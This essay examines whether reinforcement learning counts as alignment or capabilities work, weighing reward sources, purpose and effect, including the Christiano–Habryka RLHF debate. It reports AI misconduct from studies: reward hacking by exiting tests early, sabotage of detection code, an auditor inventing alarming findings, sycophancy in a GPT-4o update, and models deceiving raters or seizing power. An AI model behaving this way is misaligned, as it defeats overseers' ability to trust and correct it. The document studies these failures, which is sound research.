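The update rule is the same for a multiplication problem and a nerve-agent prompt, so the source of the reward looks like a better basis for a label. Roughly, training would count as alignment work if the reward comes from people's judgments or from an AI applying a written constitution, because it would teach the model what people value. It would count as capabilities work if the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a known answer or a set of software tests, because it would teach the model to solve problems.

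There is a decent argument for this rule. No simple program can compute whether a refusal is fair or an apology tactful, so developers who care about these qualities have to get the information from people at some point. The answer to 17 × 6 doesn't depend on anybody's values. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) more or less assumes the first half of the rule, describing RLHF as a way to make a model conform to human expectations and calling that process alignment. The rule also sorts the earlier table of papers, from Christiano and colleagues to Chen and colleagues, about as their authors would. In those papers, rewards for mathematics came from checks of correctness, while rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness came from judgments. Finally, an outsider can inspect a reward without guessing at anyone's motives, which would matter to a regulator.

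### How developers produce a reward

Most human feedback takes the form of comparisons. To turn comparisons into a reward, developers fit a reward model by minimizing

loss = − average of log( 1 / (1 + e^(r₋ − r₊)) )

Here r₊ is the score that the reward model gives to the response a person preferred, and r₋ is its score for the other one. The fraction is Christiano and colleagues' formula for the probability of the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so fitting pushes the preferred response's score above the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. The formula also places no restriction on what people compare, which could be two apologies or two sorting algorithms.

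With AI feedback, a language model chooses between two answers. In Constitutional AI, it chose according to written principles, but a developer can just as easily ask it to choose the more useful answer.

Automatic checks need no judge during training. A program compares the final answer with a reference, or runs the model's code against tests, and usually returns 1 or 0. People still decide what the check covers, and the tests can be incomplete.

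Written rubrics are the hardest type to classify. A rubric lists what a good response to a particular prompt should contain, and a grader, usually another model, scores the response against the list. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, built a training set at OpenAI in which every conversation has such criteria. In one conversation, a user is drafting a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a trial that the assistant cited earlier. The criteria require the response to retract the claim, avoid invented citations, and summarize the evidence on Crohn's separately from the evidence on ulcerative colitis. Retracting a false claim is a matter of honesty, while separating the evidence on two diseases takes medical knowledge, so the rule would need different labels for different lines of the same rubric.

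### Preferences can teach skill, and checks can teach conduct

Bai and colleagues' work provides a counterexample to the first half of the rule. Their training on human preferences raised the programming scores of models that could already code. That gain may be a side effect, but a company can also use human judgments to improve programming deliberately, by paying programmers to pick the better of two programs and training a model on their choices.

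Human approval can also make a model less honest. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes that probably contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Classifying by source makes the new reward alignment work, because it came from human preferences. A defender of the rule could call it failed alignment work, but that label would depend on what OpenAI was trying to do rather than on where the reward came from.

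Automatic checks can also reward good conduct if someone can define it precisely. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, the model that answered Lambert's question about the president so concisely, partly on prompts with checkable instructions, such as a length limit that a program can verify by counting words. Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment" to mean doing what the user asked, so this training fits their use of the term.

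Honesty about uncertainty is checkable too. Suppose a model must state its confidence c, between 0 and 1, that its answer is right, and a program then computes

reward = 1 − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.76 on average if it reports 0.6, but only 0.60 if it claims certainty. The average is highest when the stated confidence equals the true success rate, so this check rewards the model for admitting doubt. It has an obvious loophole, though. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, report a confidence of 0, and collect the full reward. The natural repair is to add y to the reward, so that correct answers pay as well. After that, the same automatic check trains both honesty and accuracy, and the rule has no good label for it.

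A project at Anthropic changed the kind of reward it used without changing its purpose. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then used a binary reward on target models in which they had planted the behavior, so the correct answer was known. The auditor gamed both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. The team then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, which was harder to game, and added harmless targets to keep false alarms rare. Trained this way, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the newer and more powerful Opus 4.6.

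Both before and after the team dropped the binary reward, this project was safety research that aimed to make a model better at a difficult investigative task. It would be odd to say that dropping the reward turned it from capabilities research into alignment research.

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek-R1 is a useful test of this classification because its developers combined many kinds of reward. They first fine-tuned the base model, without any reward, on several thousand examples of long reasoning written in a readable, conversational style.

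Next came reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had tended to mix languages while reasoning, so Guo and colleagues added a reward for language consistency, which a program can compute as the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance in their tests, but they kept it because people find the result easier to read. This loss is a small alignment tax that came from an automatically computed reward.

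The team then used the resulting model to generate solutions and kept the good ones. They fine-tuned on about 600,000 of these reasoning examples and about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general prompts. Its reward was a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language-consistency reward

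The reasoning term again came from automatic checks. For general prompts, the reward came from a helpfulness reward model, a harmlessness reward model, and a format check. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it, while the harmlessness model scored both the reasoning and the answer.

Guo and colleagues trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, so these "preferences" did not come directly from people either. They had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times, shuffling the order of the answers, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

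The last stage raised the model's scores by about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and about 17 on ArenaHard, two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares answers as a stand-in for users. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. These results give the rule some support, because adding preference rewards mostly improved what those rewards measure. But here the rewards largely measure how much a judge likes the answers, which is also a large part of what makes a model sell.

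One could divide the last stage into a capabilities part and an alignment part by counting what share of the prompts had checks and what share had reward models. The effects of the two parts are harder to separate, because every update changes the same parameters, and a gain on AlpacaEval could come partly from each.

### Safe-completions and a reward that multiplies

Unlike a sum of rewards, OpenAI's reward for GPT-5's safety training does not have separate terms. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace training in which a model either complies fully or refuses outright. In their example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

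The new training starts with fine-tuning on examples in which the model reasons about a written safety policy and picks one of three responses: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for full compliance with the policy and 0 for a severe violation, with borderline cases in between. The helpfulness score h is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's underlying goals in some other way, for example with a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product:

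r = h × s

With made-up scores, four responses to the pyrotechnics question might come out as follows.

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that points to safety standards and licensed operators | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

If OpenAI had added the scores instead, the full technical details would still have earned 0.9. Because OpenAI multiplied them, no amount of helpfulness makes up for a severe violation, and a safe but useless answer earns very little.

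It also means that nobody can say how much of the reward is for safety. Raising h from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.2 to the reward when s is 1 and nothing when s is 0. Under the rule as stated, all of this training is alignment work, because both scores are judgments. Yet on a harmless request, where any sensible answer has s = 1, the reward equals h, and training only makes the model more useful.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. On prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. So most of the measured benefit of this safety method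 was in helpfulness. The production models showed a similar pattern, though they differ in much more than their safety training. GPT-5 Thinking's responses were rated safe 90% of the time, compared with 85% for o3, and were rated more helpful in 56% of comparisons, compared with 32% for o3.

Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, the new version gave unsafe answers somewhat more often to malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

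The helpfulness gain is partly due to how helpfulness was measured. The automatic grader scores answers from 1 to 4 and gives a bare refusal a 1, so a model that learns to add safety advice or alternatives to its refusals will score higher almost by definition. This probably explains why the largest gain in the controlled comparison, more than one point, was on malicious requests. Human reviewers, who picked the more helpful of two answers, also favored the new version, so the grader's scale doesn't explain all of the improvement.

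### Effects beyond the target of the reward

One problem with the rule is that a reward can target several things at once. Another arises if training against a reward changes behavior that the reward doesn't concern.

The best-known case is Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used synthetic documents or prompts to give a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic had used for its production models, where passing tests earned the reward. The model learned to cheat, for instance by ending the program early in a way that the testing software recorded as a success. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting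 reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Under the rule, this was a capabilities run because software tests supplied the reward, but its most important result was a change in the model's apparent values. Two other findings also count against the rule. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts, which is alignment work under the rule, made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Changing the training prompts to describe cheating as acceptable largely eliminated the wider misbehavior, even though the model still learned to cheat and the reward came from the same source.

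The team deliberately taught the model how to cheat and chose environments where cheating worked, so this experiment does not show that ordinary training on tests makes models malicious.

Good behavior can spread as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with conversations about honesty, fairness, caution and similar traits. They also trained a baseline model with the same amount of computation but without the replacement. Across 53 independently constructed evaluations, the model trained on the conversations beat the baseline on 44 and improved on it by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. In a separate run, they used only conversations about health for the 5%, and the model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health,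 including tests of cheating in code and of deception in its reasoning.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiment with public tools and 100 steps of GRPO. They reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room for improvement. It's still unclear how general the effect is.

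Why would a reward change something it doesn't measure? Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an answer borrowed from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that one can read off from the text, the change in its average level T is exactly

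ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is a special case of the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in a population under selection. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and half don't. If a training step makes each agreeing answer 1.1 times as likely and each other answer 0.9 times as likely, the covariance between agreement and these multipliers is 0.05, and agreement rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if the reward doesn't explicitly measure agreement, as long as agreeing answers tend to earn higher rewards.

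Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions whose prompts could include a suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, then measured whether the trained model would switch its answer to follow a wrong suggestion. When the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion. When they had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, the model did not learn to do this. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so following suggestions presumably increased the reward only when they were right more often than that.

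Here a verifiable reward for correct arithmetic produced a kind of sycophancy, although human approval was not part of the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest that a developer who notices an unwanted trait could subtract a penalty for it from the reward. The reward would then combine an arithmetic check with a term about conduct, and a rule that classifies training by the source of its reward would again have to classify the two parts separately.

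*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related idea to predict how behaviors will change during reinforcement learning. In its approximation, a behavior gains weight with each batch in proportion to

(share of answers showing the behavior) × (average advantage of those answers)

If two behaviors have the same average advantage, one that appears in 20% of answers gains twenty times as much per batch as one that appears in 1%. The report compares predictions of this kind with the results of 318 training runs. A model's behavior before reinforcement learning helped predict its behavior afterward, but reinforcement learning could still make a behavior much more or less common.

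In December 2026 a group led by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, proposed a formal framework for the same question in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework, called "Trait Selection Decomposition", measures which pressures in training make a given trait more or less common. The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it across several training pipelines. The group wants to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can address the cause. On this approach one would have to measure which traits a training run selects for, because knowing that the reward came from unit tests or from human raters would not be enough.

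Such effects don't always appear. Apollo Research and OpenAI had earlier developed a test for "reward seekers", models that come to care about pleasing their grader. They took checkpoints from different points in a training run with verifiable rewards, used synthetic documents to teach each one what its grader and another authority, such as users or the law, would like, and tracked which of the two it preferred to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two results could both be right, since this was a single replication on one model.

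### New abilities or old ones

The second half of the rule depends on verifiable rewards teaching problem-solving, which researchers dispute. Shao and colleagues found that their training made the model answer correctly more often but did not increase the number of questions it could solve in at least one of many attempts. Several later papers offer similar evidence.

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, concluded that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviors that a model learned in pre-training. They trained models from scratch, so they knew what the pre-training data contained. *Select and Improve* (2026) also attributes much of the gain from reinforcement learning to the model selecting among strategies already in its pre-training data. The model can learn to use different strategies for different problems. Getting better at carrying out a strategy was sometimes only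 a secondary source of the gain.

In short runs, the gain may be even more superficial. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) scores answers to mathematics questions both strictly and leniently, and finds that GRPO greatly increased strict accuracy but changed lenient accuracy only modestly. The models had mostly learned to present answers so that a grading program could extract them. The internal features that grew stronger as the reward rose mainly tracked things like paragraph breaks, markdown and the boundaries between reasoning steps.

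The line between drawing out an ability and creating one is not obvious. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% per attempt, the model in one sense already had the ability, but a user who asks only once is now far more likely to get a solution.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) partly reconciles the two views. It studies agents that have to switch to a new action after their own attempts fail in a simple artificial world. Agents trained with GRPO learned the new action only when the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with it was above a threshold. They then applied the action under other rules too. Below the threshold, training only strengthened what the agents already tended to do.

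The size of a run therefore matters a lot. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training. A type of solution that appeared once in 100,000 answers would have appeared about 53 times, which may be enough to reinforce it, while one that appeared once in a billion would almost certainly never have appeared. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments covered only one algorithm and one kind of conflict between old habits and new actions. An initial test on a real language model, OLMo-3-7B, covered only single decisions because the model could not yet play whole games reliably.

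If verifiable rewards mostly draw out existing abilities, they do to mathematical ability roughly what Dung and Mai say the "alignment process" does to capabilities in general. The contrast between teaching values and teaching problem-solving would then lose much of its basis. That wouldn't make the training harmless or unimportant, because a gain as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's on the AIME changes what people can do with a model, wherever the ability came from.

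If they create abilities, the capabilities label fits better, at least for runs long enough to find something new. But then it's hard to see why preference rewards should be exempt, since a reward model that favors better code could also reinforce a rare, successful approach until it became common. Telling whether either kind of run created an ability requires knowing the model's success rate before training and how many attempts it made, which can't be inferred from the source of the reward.

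## Classifying by purpose or by effect: the dispute over RLHF

Neither the algorithm nor the source of the reward settles whether a project counts as safety work, so people often judge it by its purpose (what the researchers were trying to do) or its effect (what changed compared with a world in which they hadn't done the work). These two tests can give opposite answers, and people have argued about this most over RLHF. Researchers worried about misaligned AI developed it, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

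The effect test compares a technique with the next best alternative, which is usually better than nothing. When Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human judgments to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, they also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* recounts that the hand-written reward also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. In that experiment, human feedback therefore improved the backflip but wasn't needed to produce one. Nobody can run the same comparison on the AI industry, so people have to guess what effect RLHF had in the case of ChatGPT.

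### Christiano's defense of his research

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano defended the RLHF research he had done at OpenAI. His argument starts from a view he had held since 2015. In the simplest plausible approach to alignment, people (perhaps with AI assistants) rate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and developers train the system to take highly rated actions. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system could behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. He was unsure whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society. Either way, many of the proposed remedies also train a system on expensive evaluations.

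Christiano says that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to had little interest in the deeper problems with this kind of training because they thought it was impractical for more mundane reasons. He wanted to show that the basic version worked so that people would start working on the remedies. He first considered using feedback generated by a program, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that human feedback would be more compelling.

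Christiano thinks it is hard to make progress on the difficult problems before somebody has built the basic solution. A researcher who warns that RLHF won't fix some speculative problem will persuade few people if nobody has implemented RLHF or observed the problem. More ambitious proposals need the same techniques. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and training still depends on learning a reward from the judge's verdicts. Researchers also find out which plans are too complicated to work by building things, and without that they have only opinions about it.

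The main objection to RLHF is that it brings dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He thought RLHF would matter more over time, but that somebody would also be more certain to develop it for commercial reasons. He expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of capabilities progress in general, since they are few, they aren't trying to speed it up, and extra effort in a crowded field brings diminishing returns.

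He also doubted that a delay would help much. If developers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate what the models could do, and progress would be more abrupt once they found out. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, so time gained earlier is worth less. He compared holding back RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that the public will dislike taxes more.

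In a footnote he added long after writing the essay, Christiano made what he called a wild guess at the harm. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models probably made him one of the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, though not one of the top 10. He estimated that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

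He did not think this made all RLHF research alignment research. He did not accept "a vague association" between progress in the two as enough, and asked for an argument that a project addresses some important failure. His examples include making failures much rarer than the training data can reveal, getting correct answers in areas where human overseers can't easily judge them, and fixing cases where a model seems to know something that it isn't telling its users. He also wanted researchers to create small, controlled examples of the failures they fear. This is a stricter purpose test than asking about motives, because a project that only made RLHF cheaper for customer service would fail it even if its researchers were worried about AI.

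A method's original purpose is also easy to misremember. One commenter on Christiano's essay found it strange that people had developed both GPT and RLHF as alignment strategies, given how useful both were for capabilities. Christiano replied that Alec Radford had introduced GPT-style pre-training at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment. The commenter looked it up and agreed.

People can also feel pressure not to question a stated purpose. The historical essay *What just happened?* argues that people twisted the concept of "alignment research" toward boosting capabilities. Its author recalls strongly downvoting an earlier post on the subject, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

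### ChatGPT and the $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, made the opposing case in a reply to Christiano. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he guessed that this amounted to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Habryka said he had been warning people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and that the research's defenders had often disagreed with him on this point.

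Christiano found the figure unreasonable at first, partly because he took it to be about OpenAI. Habryka meant the whole industry, including what Google and Microsoft spend internally. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that it varies by about 50% depending on the year and that half of that variation depends on which products succeed. That half comes to $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of it.

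Once Christiano and Habryka had agreed on what they were counting, Christiano said he was probably willing to accept that ChatGPT had increased investment by 2% to 5%. He estimated that not releasing it would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was three to five times as harmful as average AI spending because more of it would go directly toward AGI. He also worried about large companies joining the race, because he considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI labs and expected them to make regulation harder.

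Their estimates of ChatGPT's overall effect ended up within a factor of about ten of each other. They disagreed more about how much of that effect to attribute to RLHF. Habryka said at least half, which would make RLHF's share of his estimate four weeks or more. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He thought it succeeded mainly because it talked directly to ordinary users, was easy to try, and surprised people who had not noticed how good language models had become.

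As evidence, he cited two OpenAI models from 2022: text-davinci-002, which had only supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He had seen comparisons showing real but modest differences between them. Another commenter agreed that the free chat interface explained most of the excitement. Someone else had tried small Turing tests with text-davinci-002 and found the results unimpressive, but noticed on the day ChatGPT was released that it was much better at dialogue.

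Older evidence gives less support to the claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. RLHF clearly beat imitation in the 2020 summarization study, which Christiano co-wrote, though better summaries don't necessarily make a product more popular. Habryka was also more concerned with bad answers than with average quality. He argued that RLHF gives developers finer control over what a chatbot says, including whether it says anything controversial, which had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots.

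In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and it insulted and threatened some users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the best alternative to RLHF had produced a product that wasn't economically viable. Others blamed poor training, because the Bing chatbot often repeated itself and earlier models without RLHF did not. The chatbot also searched the web, so users could plant pages for it to find. If Gwern was right, the episode somewhat supports Habryka's view, but the comparison is between two companies' products that differed in several ways.

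### How soon others would have done it

Christiano expected that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and he saw the value of his own work as making it available earlier. He believed that ChatGPT was built by the team of John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would have found RLHF or something equally good.

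Habryka was not persuaded by this example because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization. He wanted to see an RLHF team at a company that Christiano's circle had not influenced. He knew of no capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, except perhaps Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

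Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano rejected both conclusions. He argued that most of what science and engineering achieve is to make things happen sooner, so work can matter even if someone else would eventually have done it. He added that one would have to weigh any harm against the work's benefits.

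Those benefits have to be discounted using the same assumed delay as the harms, though. If a commercial team would have produced RLHF a year later, Christiano's group gets credit for one extra year of alignment research building on it and blame for one extra year of commercial use. The two periods could still differ in length, because the early version might be useful to researchers well before it is useful to customers, as Christiano had hoped.

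By his own account, it didn't go very well. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. He considered this the best argument against his impact, because alignment researchers could have left RLHF for others to develop and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models. He thought the best argument that his work did harm concerned safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, rather than RLHF.

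### The objection that RLHF hides problems

Some critics think RLHF makes alignment harder even if it doesn't affect the speed of progress. It trains models to avoid behavior people can recognize as bad, so a model may look aligned because its remaining faults are the ones people miss. Developers would then lose their warning signs, and policymakers might see little reason to worry.

Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak overseers whose mistakes a stronger overseer can catch. He added that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading the people who rate them. He also thought the objection was too optimistic about what would happen without RLHF, because companies whose models misbehaved would probably use some other quick fix and could add RLHF later.

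The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, described how the hiding could happen. People often prefer an impressive falsehood that looks well reasoned to "I don't know". Ordinary text that looks well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other information, and a pre-trained model preserves some of that connection. Reinforcement learning pushes the model toward whatever raters approve of, which can break the connection. Davidad thought it safer to leave the model unchanged, sample many answers, and keep one that the raters like.

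He raised this in the comments on a December 2022 post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and the reply was mathematical. With the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × e^(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Shlegeris did not see why sampling from this distribution should generally cause worse problems than filtering does.

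Another commenter, LawrenceC, gave an example in which it can. Suppose a model can produce a million equally likely ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100. It can also produce one equally likely nonsense sentence, to which the reward model mistakenly gives 100,000. If developers pick at random among sentences with rewards above 99, they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the nonsense. With reinforcement learning, β has to be at least about 7,200 to keep the nonsense from becoming more likely than all the other sentences combined. At that setting, a sentence with a reward of 100 is only 1.4% more likely than one with a reward of 0, so training has almost no useful effect. Capping the rewards would fix this example, but it wouldn't help if raters consistently liked a subtler falsehood. A third commenter pointed out that strong filtering can also select for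 such falsehoods.

Later experiments partly support both sides. In Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, RLHF on chat prompts made a misaligned model behave well in conversation while it kept misbehaving as an agent, which is close to what the critics feared. But researchers learned this by training a model with RLHF and testing it, as Christiano had recommended. AXRP's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024) describes a similar aim for Emmons's work on deception, which is to "mathematically pin down" how such failures could arise in RLHF as companies use it.

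### Improving RLHF or building on it

Shlegeris (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, complained that asking whether RLHF is an alignment strategy or "just capabilities research" conflates several questions. He thought that training a very powerful system on ratings from unaided humans was pretty likely to go badly. Raters might not know whether an action was good, or might be wrong about it, in which case training would teach the system to deceive them. Even with perfect ratings, a system could wait for an opportunity to seize power. Shlegeris did expect good plans to include some form of training on an overseer's evaluations as one component. He compared this to backpropagation, the procedure for computing updates to a neural network, which every plan will probably use but nobody calls an alignment technique.

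Shlegeris used this distinction to judge which research to encourage. Research that improves RLHF itself, for instance by getting the same result from fewer human ratings, probably helps alignment a little, but it may also boost capabilities. He normally advised people against doing it and funders against paying for it, and thought that those who did it should keep it private or at least not promote it. He was much keener on research that uses RLHF as a building block, such as giving human raters AI assistants, or having a team search for inputs on which the model behaves very badly and training on those. He expected a large fraction of the best alignment research to use RLHF in this way.

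Davidad called this the key claim in the post and noted that Shlegeris had given no direct justification for it. The line also may not separate work by its effects. A commenter on the post argued that needing fewer ratings would let developers get them from experts with plenty of time to think, which could help oversight as much as several rounds of debate between AI systems judged by rushed laypeople. Training on adversarial inputs, by contrast, reduces offensive answers, which the commenter thought were probably one reason Google had not yet released its language models. On that account, the building-block research could have sped up commercial use more than the improvement to RLHF would have.

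Shlegeris's distinction is probably more useful for judging a particular project than for sorting the field. Researchers who propose to reduce the number of ratings could name the oversight problem this would help solve, and a funder could check whether their experiments address it. This is still a test of purpose, close to Christiano's. Shlegeris was less confident than either Christiano or Habryka about the effect of past RLHF work. He thought it quite plausible that the work had noticeably sped up AGI, and that the speedup was probably bad.

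### Capabilities externalities and relative improvement

In a 2022 paper on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a way to measure effects within a single research project. They define a capabilities externality as an increase in a model's general capabilities as a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. They count accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems among these general capabilities. They think greater capabilities have mixed effects on safety, because a more intelligent model may avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

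Their test compares how much a method improves a safety metric with how much it improves measures that correlate with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The method passes if it improves safety relative to capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise more cautious researchers to look for methods with almost no effect on capabilities.

Safety often improves with capabilities anyway, so the comparison has to allow for the usual trend. If a safety metric normally rises by k points for each point of capability, one can write the relative improvement as

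(change in safety) − k × (change in capability)

If k is 0.5, a method that adds two points of safety and four points of capability has a relative improvement of zero, because ordinary capabilities progress would have produced the same safety gain. A method that adds two points of safety and no capability has a relative improvement of two.

Their main example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Image models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection without making the model more accurate. The trend in a related series of posts that Hendrycks co-wrote suggests that even a model with perfect ImageNet accuracy would reach only about 88% on a detection measure where 100% is perfect.

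Hendrycks and Mazeika are skeptical of RLHF. They write that researchers often present preferences about tasks as "human values", and that training on these can make models more intelligent in general because "users prefer smarter models". Companies had been collecting similar feedback for years to improve advertising, search and translation. They suggest modeling things like fairness, friendship and freedom from suffering instead, which reveal less about how to do tasks in general. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, which they count as a capability, and calibration and honesty, which they consider safer targets. The posts go further and list helpfulness and following clear instructions among the general capabilities. By that standard, most of what InstructGPT improved was capabilities, regardless of the work's purpose.

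Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that everyone else will advance capabilities anyway. They take the second point as a reason for safety researchers not to work on capabilities, while Christiano used it to argue that his own contribution to capabilities did little harm.

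The test is much easier to apply than Habryka's estimate, but it measures something else. InstructGPT scored worse on translation and reading comprehension benchmarks, so a test that used only those might find no externality. Habryka's $10 billion came from customers and investors, who wanted a model that was pleasant to use and didn't embarrass anyone. According to the related posts, safer systems are easier to deploy, so even a pure safety improvement could bring dangerous AI closer, but this effect is very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities. That may be true of anomaly detection, but the dispute is about whether it is true of RLHF.

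### The case for a negative alignment tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay from the technology company AE Studio, argues roughly that avoiding capabilities externalities is a mistake if companies adopt only the safety methods that also improve their products. Companies and investors will push for more powerful AI in any case, it says, so the best alignment technique would improve capabilities so much that every competitor had to use it. Its main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic and better at their tasks. The leading laboratories adopted it, probably more out of competitive necessity than out of concern about catastrophe. The essay also quotes Bai and colleagues' finding that alignment training improved their large models.

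AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work, so strict separation had less support in the field than its members believed. However, a survey of opinions can't establish what effects the research has.

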